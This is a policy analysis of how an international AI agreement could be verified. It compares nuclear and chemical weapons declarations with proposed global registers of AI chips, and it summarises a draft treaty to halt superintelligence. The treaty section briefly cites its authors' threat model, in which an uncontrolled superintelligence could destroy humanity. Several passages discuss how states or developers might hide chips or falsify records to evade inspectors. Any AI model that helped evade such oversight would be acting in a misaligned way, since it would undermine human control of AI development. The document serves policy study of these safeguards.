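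Chemical declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the OPCW's *Article III* page, a new member has 30 days to declare whether it has chemical weapons, how much of each kind, and exactly where. The OPCW's *A. Declarations* lists the details required, including the coordinates of each storage site, a diagram showing the bunkers, and a list of contents that covers even unfilled munitions. Members must also declare their production plants, including some that closed decades ago, and submit a plan for destroying them.

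The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better precedent for an agreement between great powers. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, under the same rules as every other member, and inspectors watched both countries destroy them. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards, by contrast, apply only to states without nuclear weapons, so the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI chips, have never had to give the IAEA a complete nuclear inventory.

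### Balancing the books

Inspectors check nuclear declarations mainly by material accounting, which works like a shop's stocktaking:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock found

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and discards 2 kg in waste. It should have 248 kg left. If inspectors find 245 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. That plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have stolen it, or the difference may be measurement error, because nobody can measure a tonne of plutonium in solution to within a kilogram.

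To decide how large a discrepancy matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The 1972 text uses the term without giving figures, which the agency set separately. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and aims to detect a loss on a similar timescale:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts | Detection goal |
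|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The method works less well at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore add cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

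Accounting also depends on a complete opening inventory. If a state leaves 50 kg of material out of its initial report and never mixes it with the declared stock, its books can still balance every year.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had a safeguards agreement from 1972. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were enriching uranium there in other buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

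Iraq's secret uranium enrichment was discovered only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare any material it could use in nuclear weapons, and Iraq replied that it had none. In late June inspectors photographed lorries carrying away large magnets for separating uranium isotopes. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium.

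Iraq had separated only a few grams of plutonium and made little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium, far less than a significant quantity, though it was building plants to make much more. The material it had declared posed a greater danger. In 1990 Iraq began a secret effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a bomb before inspectors noticed. Inspectors visited about every six months, and the conversion might have taken only weeks. The Gulf War stopped the effort, which Iraq did not disclose until 1995.

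The IAEA concluded from Iraq and later events in North Korea that it also had to look for undeclared material. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that states may choose to sign. Those that do must also declare their uranium mines, the factories that make enrichment equipment, relevant research and every building on their nuclear sites. The first declaration is due within 180 days. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

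The Protocol covers both nuclear material and a state's means of making it. A comparable AI declaration would list chip factories and empty data centres as well as chips. About 140 states have brought the Protocol into force, which suggests that governments will accept broader inspections once a narrower system has visibly failed.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the country filed its initial report on 4 May, almost four weeks early. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in 1990 from damaged fuel rods.

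Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon and analysed the dust. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium, and chemical separation removes the americium already present, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only one. The plutonium also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation.

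The inspectors knew within months that the declaration was wrong, but not whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium. They could probably have found out at two sites where American satellite images suggested nuclear waste was stored. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to see them under a clause in its standard agreement that allows a special inspection when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision in June, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had in 1992. American intelligence agencies thought at the time that it might have enough for one or two bombs.

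### South Africa's past production

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before joining the NPT on 10 July 1991. Its initial report that October listed its uranium but did not mention the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk told the public about them on 24 March 1993.

Inspectors had to work out whether the declared uranium was all that the country had ever enriched. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and estimated how much uranium-235 remained in its depleted uranium waste. A simplified example shows why this was hard. A hundred tonnes of natural uranium contains about 711 kg of uranium-235. If about 400 kg is in the waste, about 311 kg must have gone into the product. But if the waste contains 0.42 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.40 per cent, the estimated uranium-235 in the product falls by 20 kg, most of a significant quantity.

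The agency found an apparent discrepancy in 1992, but after more work it concluded in 1993 that South Africa's declaration was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The government had kept the plant's records and invited inspectors to go almost anywhere. Even so, the agency warned that nobody can be certain an inventory is complete where a large programme has run for years.

For AI, the equivalent records are the logs of past training runs, which a developer can delete in seconds. The standard safeguards agreement requires states to keep nuclear records for at least five years. Governments could set a similar rule for the logs of large clusters now, before they agree on who may read them.

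### Syria's unfinished declaration

Syria joined the chemical convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 locations and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped remove the chemicals in 2014 and then destroy them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

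Assad's government amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in March 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare where those weapons had come from and what else it had. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 it became the first member to lose its voting rights.

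The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, as the draft treaty on superintelligence would. No member of the convention has ever demanded one, even of Syria.

Inspectors got much better access after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 further locations may have been part of the programme. If all of them were, Assad's declaration covered only about a fifth of the sites. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these locations and had just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from another site. Nineteen of the 26 problems inspectors had raised since 2014 were still open.

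In June Syria's new government declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that the bombs were empty.

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July to reward its cooperation, the Associated Press reported in *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), although the OPCW still did not consider Syria's declaration complete. This seems sensible, because a government that expects punishment for every correction has a reason to stop making them. The same argument supports an amnesty on smuggled chips.

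By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents, but its foreign minister said that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed others (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). In November OPCW inspectors found more equipment that was probably part of the chemical weapons programme, according to Syria's state news agency (SANA, *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*). Later that month the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

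Iraq's fuller account followed a military defeat, and Syria's followed the fall of its government. South Africa had already decided to give up its weapons. An AI agreement could not count on any of these happening in the United States or China.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a version of the nuclear system for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An International AI Agency would develop common standards for national rules on frontier AI, monitor whether countries and companies follow them, and help members share the benefits of the technology. The IAEA similarly both promotes nuclear power and inspects it.

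The agency would grow out of existing bodies. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and share their results, and governments would agree on common standards at international summits. The agency would then check companies' statements against the rules and independent findings, and try out remote monitoring that does not reveal what a chip is computing. Inspections of data centres would come last. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

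Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, to encourage countries to join. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. He argues that chips suit such a system even better than nuclear equipment does, because many steps in producing AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

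National rules have become a weaker foundation since Belfield wrote. He counted on the American reporting order, which has since been revoked, and thought governments were settling on thresholds of around 10^26 FLOP, but American and European rules have diverged. The agency would probably have to write its own declaration form, as the IAEA did.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution because they are separate items with serial numbers, so two honest inspectors who count the chips in the same data hall should get the same total. Inspectors also find nuclear material in countable items, such as fuel rods, much easier to check than liquids or powders. Designs for a global chip register rely on chips being easy to count.

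But chips emit no radiation and leave no dust that inspectors could test. If North Korea had trained a forbidden model at Yongbyon and then removed the machines, inspectors could not have detected it by swabbing the walls. A cluster gives off heat and draws power only while it runs, and the trained model is a file that somebody can copy and hide anywhere. Inspectors would therefore find it much harder to reconstruct past training than past enrichment, unless the developer or its cloud company had kept the records.

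Chips are also in ordinary business use worldwide. A stock of 8,000 H100s is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. If that is the rough "significant quantity", the world had about 2,000 significant quantities in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's higher estimate. Inspection can still work when civilian stocks are large. The IAEA safeguards more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, most of it plutonium in used fuel from power stations.

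A state cannot quickly make a bomb from that fuel, because it must first extract the plutonium in a special plant, which takes months and which inspectors can watch. By contrast, a cluster used to answer customers' questions can start training within minutes. In this respect, AI chips resemble chlorine, which treats drinking water but has also been used as a weapon in Syria. The chemical convention lets members keep chlorine for peaceful purposes but forbids them to use it as a weapon. Whether a stock is allowed therefore depends on its owner's purpose, which inspectors cannot learn from an inventory.

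Detection goals would have to be correspondingly short. The one-month goal for separated plutonium would be too long for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP between two monthly visits. On 8,000 H100s, the same run would be at most about a twelfth finished when a monthly inspector first found it. Periodic visits could work for small clusters, but large ones would need instruments that report continuously.

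The amount that matters also changes faster for chips than for plutonium. The agency has used a figure of eight kilograms of plutonium for decades, because the physics of a bomb stays the same. If developers needed half as many operations each year to reach a given capability, then three years from now 1,000 H100s would be enough to do what takes 8,000 today. Inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites, and the omission of 2,000 chips from a declaration would become more serious over time.

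Belfield sees rapid progress as an advantage because it makes chips hard to stockpile. A company that stops buying new ones soon falls behind its competitors, but a state that only wants to cross a fixed limit can use old chips. His point is stronger over a longer period, because chips fail and most will probably be worn out or uneconomic within a decade or so. By contrast, half of any plutonium-239 that North Korea hid in 1992 will still exist in 24,000 years. If governments reliably counted every new chip, an incomplete first inventory would eventually matter less.

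### Whether the comparison helps

Critics began to attack the idea of an IAEA for AI soon after public figures proposed it in 2023. Some argued that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that important governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing will show how serious the threat is. The incidents of 2026 and the American and Chinese promise to share information on the dangers support his case, although sharing information is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

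Other critics objected that AI is software, which can't be physically secured. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but points out that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. His reply holds as long as that remains true, and he acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. His concession about finished models also means that an agency could do little about a model once somebody had copied it.

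One critic said that the IAEA had "already failed". Belfield answers that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful. North Korea's case supports both views, since inspectors caught the false declaration quickly but could not make the government correct it. An AI agency would have the same weakness unless its members were willing to act on what it found, for example by cutting off chip supplies. That threat would work against a country that imports its chips, but much less well against the United States, which designs most of them, or against China as its own production grows.

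Trager and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, modelled on the body that oversees civil aviation. Their International AI Organisation would check whether each country regulates its developers properly, instead of inspecting the developers directly. Governments might accept this more easily because foreign inspectors would not need to enter their data centres. But the proposal relies on national regulators being honest, and in Iraq and Syria the government itself was hiding the weapons.

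Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of US-China rivalry, chip export controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could harmonise its members' rules, but it would receive no declaration from China, so an American government considering a pause would still have to rely on its own intelligence.

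## Designs for a world register of AI chips

An agency that inspected data centres would first need a list of the chips it expected to find. Several researchers have designed such a list for the whole world, with an entry for each AI chip, its owner and usually its location. Later designs draw on a scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed for governments that want to check each other's training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2022.)

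### Shavit's scheme

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, designed a scheme to let inspectors determine what a developer had trained without seeing its data or model. It combines records from the chips, proof of what the developer trained, and a directory of chip owners.

The records would come from firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. At random times, about every ten days on average in Shavit's examples, the firmware would copy the piece of the model in the chip's memory and compute a hash of it. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the original and that nobody can turn back into the original. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would store the hash. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew when the next copy was due could load a harmless model just before it.

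Inspectors could learn nothing about the training from a hash alone, so the developer would also have to keep a transcript of every run: the training data in order, the settings, and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, they would ask for the transcript that led to it. They would then repeat a few short stretches of the training on a cluster that both sides trusted and that was isolated from the outside world. If the results matched the transcript, inspectors could use it to determine how much computing the run had used and whether it had broken any rules.

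Inspectors would use the directory to see which chips each developer owned. They would choose some at random, compare the serial numbers, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner that did not want inspectors in its building could send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

The records and the proof are useless for any chip missing from the directory. Firmware in a hidden cluster might record every step of a forbidden run, but inspectors would not know to collect the records or ask for a transcript. They would sample only the listed chips and find nothing wrong.

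The technical parts of the scheme are also unfinished, and Shavit presented it as a set of open problems. Researchers had already found ways to fake simpler proofs of training, and a state hiding a forbidden run might spend more on the fake than on the run. One of his safeguards requires developers to commit to their training data before they start. This does not obviously work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces data during training. In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues noted in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the hardware features for Shavit's snapshots were not yet available. They suggested that devices on a data centre's network could record hashes of its traffic instead. But inspectors could install those devices only in data centres they knew about, so this approach also needs a complete list of chips.

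### How many chips to check

Inspectors could check a sample of chips. Shavit calculated that checking about 60 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100s would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. A world stock of 10 million H100s would require about 6,000 checks a year. Six inspectors could do this, since he assumed that each could check at least 1,000 chips a year. A limit near 10^25 FLOP would require about 77 inspectors, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. If the 10 million chips were three times as fast as an H100, a developer would need fewer of them for the same run, and the number of inspectors would rise to about 232, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

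With these numbers, inspectors could reliably catch only runs that reached twice the limit, because a snapshot from the permitted part of a run doesn't show a violation. Shavit proposes planning the inspections around half the real limit, which roughly doubles the number of chips to check.

With the chips in use today, which do not take snapshots, inspectors could still check whether a chip is at its recorded location. If 1 per cent of the chips in a register are somewhere else, the chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is:

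0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The inspectors would therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misplaced chip. This chance hardly depends on the size of the register, which makes sampling attractive when the register lists millions of chips.

But 1 per cent of 10 million chips is 100,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. A state that diverted only 8,000 H100s could complete the same run in about a year, and 300 checks would have a 21 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips. Inspectors would need about 3,700 checks to raise that chance to 95 per cent. At Shavit's rate, one inspector could do that many in less than four years, and repeating them every month would take about 45 inspectors.

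Reporting delays would complicate the search. If a tenth of all chips changed owner or building each year, and everyone took a week to report it, about 0.2 per cent of the entries would be wrong at any moment. In 3,700 checks, inspectors would find about seven chips with late paperwork and three diverted chips, and they would have to investigate all ten. If owners had a month to report, there would be about 30 harmless errors, so a short deadline makes the sampling more useful.

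Inspectors cannot find unregistered chips by sampling from a register. If the register correctly lists 9.8 million chips but omits another 200,000, inspectors could check every listed chip without finding an error.

### Later versions of the register

Three later designs give more detail about how a register might work. One would put an international non-profit organisation in charge of it. Another is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a long catalogue of verification methods by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The third is in the Oxford-led report by Harack and colleagues.

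| | Shavit | Non-profit body | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | Chip's identifier and owner | Identifier, type of chip, owner, and anyone renting it | Chips each operator owns and where they are | Identifier and owner, possibly location |
| Updates | When an owner resells or damages a chip | Within about a week of a sale or the start of a rental | At each sale | Continuously online, or at occasional inspections |
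| Operator | A group of governments | The non-profit, with national regulators enforcing | A central regulator | Each state could answer for the chips on its territory |
| Who may see it | Inspectors, to draw samples | Everyone, unless governments object | The regulator | At first, perhaps only the state that collects it |
| Feasibility and lead time | Counting new chips "relatively straightforward"; no date | Could start with existing serial numbers; no date | High; under a year | A few years of serious work for the whole verification system |

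The non-profit's register would be the most useful for finding developers that rent their chips, since it would record large rentals as well as sales. Buyer and seller would both have to confirm a sale, so a smuggler could not falsely claim to have sold chips to someone else. Manufacturers would also pay a deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of each chip's price, which later owners would get back in instalments over five years if they kept the entry current. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the deposit would come to $150 million. An unclaimed instalment would alert the register's staff to a chip that had disappeared, even if a well-funded military programme had chosen to forgo the money.

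Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under a year assumes worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their "high" feasibility rating means only that they know of no major technical obstacle, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They also expect that finding the millions of chips already in use would be quite difficult at first. A government could probably set up the database within a year, but filling it would depend on the owners' cooperation.

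The two researchers also propose a register of data centres that have no AI chips but could house them, so that inspectors would have a list of places to look for missing chips. Their suggested threshold of one megawatt, roughly enough for 1,000 H100s, would cover thousands or tens of thousands of buildings. They would still rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several distant sites, each too small to attract attention.

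Harack and colleagues include that problem in their starting assumptions, which are deliberately worst-case. They assume that developers will lose little efficiency by training across many sites, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the number of chips needed, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. Under these assumptions, a register that exempted small or military data centres would fail, so theirs would have to cover both.

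They also consider how to tell one chip from another. A secret key inside the chip would allow the register to be updated over the internet, but they doubt that current keys would withstand an attack by a capable state. If governments accepted less frequent updates, inspectors could glue glitter to each chip and photograph it. The flakes land in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so a later photograph would show whether anyone had swapped the chip.

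*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add a declared purpose to every entry. This would be of limited use, since an operator can switch a cluster from answering questions to training within minutes. The paper's proposal for regular audits by certified outsiders is more helpful. According to the paper, tracking systems without credible checks "risk becoming symbolic rather than operational".

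### Counting chips at the factory

To find out whether a register is complete, governments need a total from another source. The best one is the number of chips that factories have made:

Missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips in the register

A register of AI chips would use the same kind of bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors use for plutonium. Suppose that factories have made 10 million chips as powerful as an H100 and that officials can trace 98 per cent of them. Running at 40 per cent of peak, the other 200,000 could together perform 8 × 10^19 operations per second and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. To be confident that nobody could complete such a run within a year, officials would have to trace 99.92 per cent of the chips, leaving only about 8,000 untraced.

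Shavit thought that inspectors could count new chips fairly reliably, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips miniaturised enough for efficient training. Inspectors could install cameras at the key machines and follow the chips from there. The company holding the unfinished parts at each stage would be responsible for any that went missing, until the finished chip reached its owner and entered the directory.

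An AI chip passes through several companies, and each company's records can be used to check the others'. A manufacturer such as TSMC first prints the circuits on a silicon wafer, which has room for about 60 dies (the bare pieces of silicon) of the H100's size. Some dies have defects, and a packaging plant joins each good one to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from another company. An H100 has five of these stacks.

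Suppose a factory processes 8,000 wafers, or 480,000 dies, and reports that 75 per cent of the dies work, so it should deliver 360,000 chips. If 80 per cent actually work, someone could divert 24,000 chips and write them off as scrap. But the diverted chips also need memory. At five memory stacks per chip, the declared output requires 1.8 million stacks. If the memory makers have delivered 1.92 million, the packaging plant has to account for the other 120,000. Some may be damaged or in a warehouse, but an inspector would know where to start asking. To hide the diversion, the chip manufacturer, the packaging plant and the memory supplier would all have to falsify their records in the same way.

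The share of dies that work is among a chip manufacturer's most closely guarded secrets, because it determines what each chip costs to make. Harack and colleagues expect companies and their governments to resist close inspection of leading factories for this kind of reason. Counting finished chips as they leave the packaging plant would reveal less, but inspectors would still need to see the rejected dies destroyed, and anyone who counted both could work out the share that had failed. The chip count might therefore have to go to an international body that published only combined figures.

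Officials would also need to record each chip's type, since 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips have as much computing power as several times that many H100s. A register that counted all chips equally could look almost complete while missing the most powerful ones.

### Chips already sold

Factory inspections can account for chips from the day the inspectors arrive. Officials would have to rely on sales records, owners' declarations and intelligence to account for chips already sold. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips then in use. By the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's higher estimate.

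New safeguards would also be hard to add to old chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that engineers could place beside an existing chip, inside a box that would disable the chip if anyone opened it. They estimate that the processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But engineers would need physical access to each chip, so they could not add the processor to chips missing from the register.

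Shavit points out that an agreement can verify less if some chips cannot be located. Epoch's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. A developer that could use all of them together would reach 10^26 FLOP in four to five days. The chips are probably spread among many owners, and the Chinese government may know where a large share of them are. But the United States could not count on either being true when deciding whether to sign an agreement.

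If sales of computing power keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, everything sold before a register begins will make up 40 per cent of the total after one year, 16 per cent after two and about 6 per cent after three. The smuggled chips, equal to about 4 per cent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, would fall to about 0.3 per cent after three years. A share that small might not matter for an agreement meant to preserve a balance between rivals. But the chips would matter as much as before for a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP, because they could still complete the run in less than a week. If an agreement also restricted the production of new chips, it would keep the old stock's share from shrinking this way, and the old stock would remain important until it wore out.

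Governments could make chips easier to find by gathering them in fewer places. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres. The owners would keep control of the chips and use them remotely, and inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit. Critics of concentrated power will dislike this because it would also make it easier for a government to switch off its smaller developers' chips.

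### Chips made in China

A factory count that covered only Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would omit the chips China makes for itself. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, already produces AI processors for Huawei without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC relies on for its most advanced chips. Chinese companies are also developing their own high-bandwidth memory. As this supply chain grows, foreign suppliers' records will cover a smaller share of China's chips.

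Outsiders could still estimate China's output from the manufacturing equipment it has imported, the size of its factories and the memory it buys abroad. But the factories can use the same equipment to make phone processors, so these figures give only an upper limit on the number of AI chips. Suppose China makes a million AI chips in a year, each a third as powerful as an H100, and outside estimates are wrong by 20 per cent. The error would equal about 67,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. Inspectors would have to enter the factories to get a more accurate count.

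China's production also weakens the threat behind most of these designs, which is that suppliers will refuse to sell to a company that does not register its chips. A Chinese company that can buy from Huawei has less to fear from this, so a world register would need the Chinese government's consent from the beginning. Scher and Thiergart recommend stricter export controls so that fewer countries have large numbers of chips and fewer governments have to agree. They acknowledge that the controls might speed up China's own production, which would make China, the most important participant, harder to include.

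A secret chip factory is less of a worry in the near future. The two researchers consider it very difficult to build a supply chain for advanced chips secretly, because it takes specialised machines and many experienced engineers. They warn that this could change if highly capable AI systems helped develop other ways of making chips.

China and the United States would each doubt the data from the other's chips, and examining the hardware would not resolve those doubts. According to Harack and colleagues, there is no known way to examine the full structure of a modern chip without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. Each country could still count the other's chips and inspect the buildings that house them, because neither requires trusting the chips' internal workings. This is a good reason to begin with a plain register and leave Shavit's snapshots for later.

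### Keeping the entries secret

A complete register would contain the location of every large AI cluster in the world, which an enemy could use to choose targets in a war. In peacetime, spies and saboteurs could use it to decide which data centres to attack, thieves could use it to find large shipments, and companies could learn how much computing power their competitors had bought. A government that discovered how far behind it was might also buy more chips, which would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

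The non-profit design would publish everything by default, so that researchers and journalists could look for false entries. This is reasonable for large commercial sites, since Epoch has already located about a hundred of them from satellite images and public documents. Publishing entries for small and military sites would reveal much more new information, and no major power is likely to accept that.

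No one needs to see the whole register to check it. A factory count requires only each country's total. Inspectors who sample chips need only the locations of the chips they choose, and Shavit's option of sending those chips to a neutral site would keep even these locations secret. That option works only if the chips record their own activity. Otherwise, a state could take a chip from a hidden data centre, show it to the inspectors and put it back.

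Harack and colleagues suggest cryptographic escrow for the locations. A state would write an entry for each site and publish only its hash. Later it would reveal some entries, on an agreed schedule or when another state challenged it, and anyone could recompute the hashes to confirm that the state had not changed those entries. Each entry would need to include a long random number, because otherwise a rival could compute the hash for every data centre it suspected and look for a match.

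Suppose a state publishes hashes for 200 sites and has falsified 20 of the entries. If other states choose ten sites at random to open and inspect, they have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. They would learn the locations of those ten sites and nothing about the other 190. The state could begin by revealing entries a year old and gradually shorten the delay as it came to trust the arrangement. With a long delay, a false entry might go unnoticed until after the forbidden training had ended.

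Escrow prevents a state from changing its declaration later, but it doesn't reveal a data centre the state left out, because a hidden site has no entry to hash. The state would still have to publish its total number of chips, which others could compare with the factory count, and the entries it opened would have to be consistent with that total.

Military sites may need more protection than this. Harack and colleagues propose that states could at first exempt a limited number of sites from some kinds of scrutiny, though the size of the exemption would show roughly how much computing power the armed forces use. The limit would have to be very low, because an exempt site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months. Alternatively, a state could publicly take responsibility for its military chips without disclosing their locations, and account for particular chips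 when challenged. The Oxford and MIRI researchers advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing those facilities.

Harack and colleagues also recommend that states start tracking chips now, even if each keeps the information to itself. A state could combine this with escrow by publishing a hash of its national register every month. The hashes would reveal nothing, but if the state later joined an agreement, it could open the old registers and prove that it had not changed them since publishing the hashes.

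## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and what it needs from registers

A register of AI chips does not restrict anyone by itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would use one to halt the development of more capable AI worldwide, potentially for decades. The four authors work at MIRI, and one of them, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote the catalogue of verification methods discussed above. They think developers may build artificial superintelligence (ASI) before anyone knows how to give it reliable goals, and that it could then kill everyone. The draft defines ASI as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

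The authors accept that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. But the draft is unusually specific about what governments would have to know about chips, and by when.

### What the draft forbids

The treaty's main rule would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need permission to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could train smaller models freely. Models that existed before the treaty would remain legal, but nobody could give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

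The ban starts at a tenth of the threshold in current European Union law and a hundredth of New York's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would reach it in about seven hours, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. The limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, is about 0.3 per cent of the compute originally used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The authors set the limits this low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods keep producing more capable models from small runs.

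To get permission for a run, a developer would have to show the treaty's technical body its code, training data and estimated total compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would then both have to approve the run in writing. At the rental prices of $2 to $3 per chip-hour used earlier, 10^22 FLOP costs only about $14,000 to $21,000, so university groups and small companies in every member country would need approval from both governments. The technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

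An Executive Council would supervise the technical body. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when all its members agreed.

### Finding the chips and bringing them together

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility that its government had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few private individuals own that many. Memory also counts toward the limit. Ten of Nvidia's H200s would exceed it because they have much more memory than H100s, though they are no faster.

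Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

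An appendix gives a timetable that starts with the largest clusters:

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | When governments should have located it | Time it needs for 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 3 days |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | Less than 29 days |
| More than 100 | Day 100 | Less than 10 months |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | Less than 5 years |

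The last row does not match the treaty text, which allows only 120 days for clusters of every size. In the appendix, owners are expected to have reported all their clusters by day 100, but the authorities have two years to find the small ones.

The intervals are still well chosen. A cluster of just under 10,000 chips could train for ten days before its deadline and reach about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of just under 1,000 could reach the same total in 100 days, and one of just under 100 could reach about 2.5 × 10^24 in two years. Each run would break the ban, but none would use much more compute than DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. These limits hold only if the authorities meet every deadline.

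The largest sites should be easy to find, since intelligence agencies probably know where they are. Satellites and electricity records are of little use for finding small clusters, so the authorities would depend on compulsory reports from owners and on several years of sales records. They could also run sting operations against dealers and pay people to hand in chips, including broken ones that somebody might repair. Inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to rule out disguised data centres, because the two use similar amounts of electricity.

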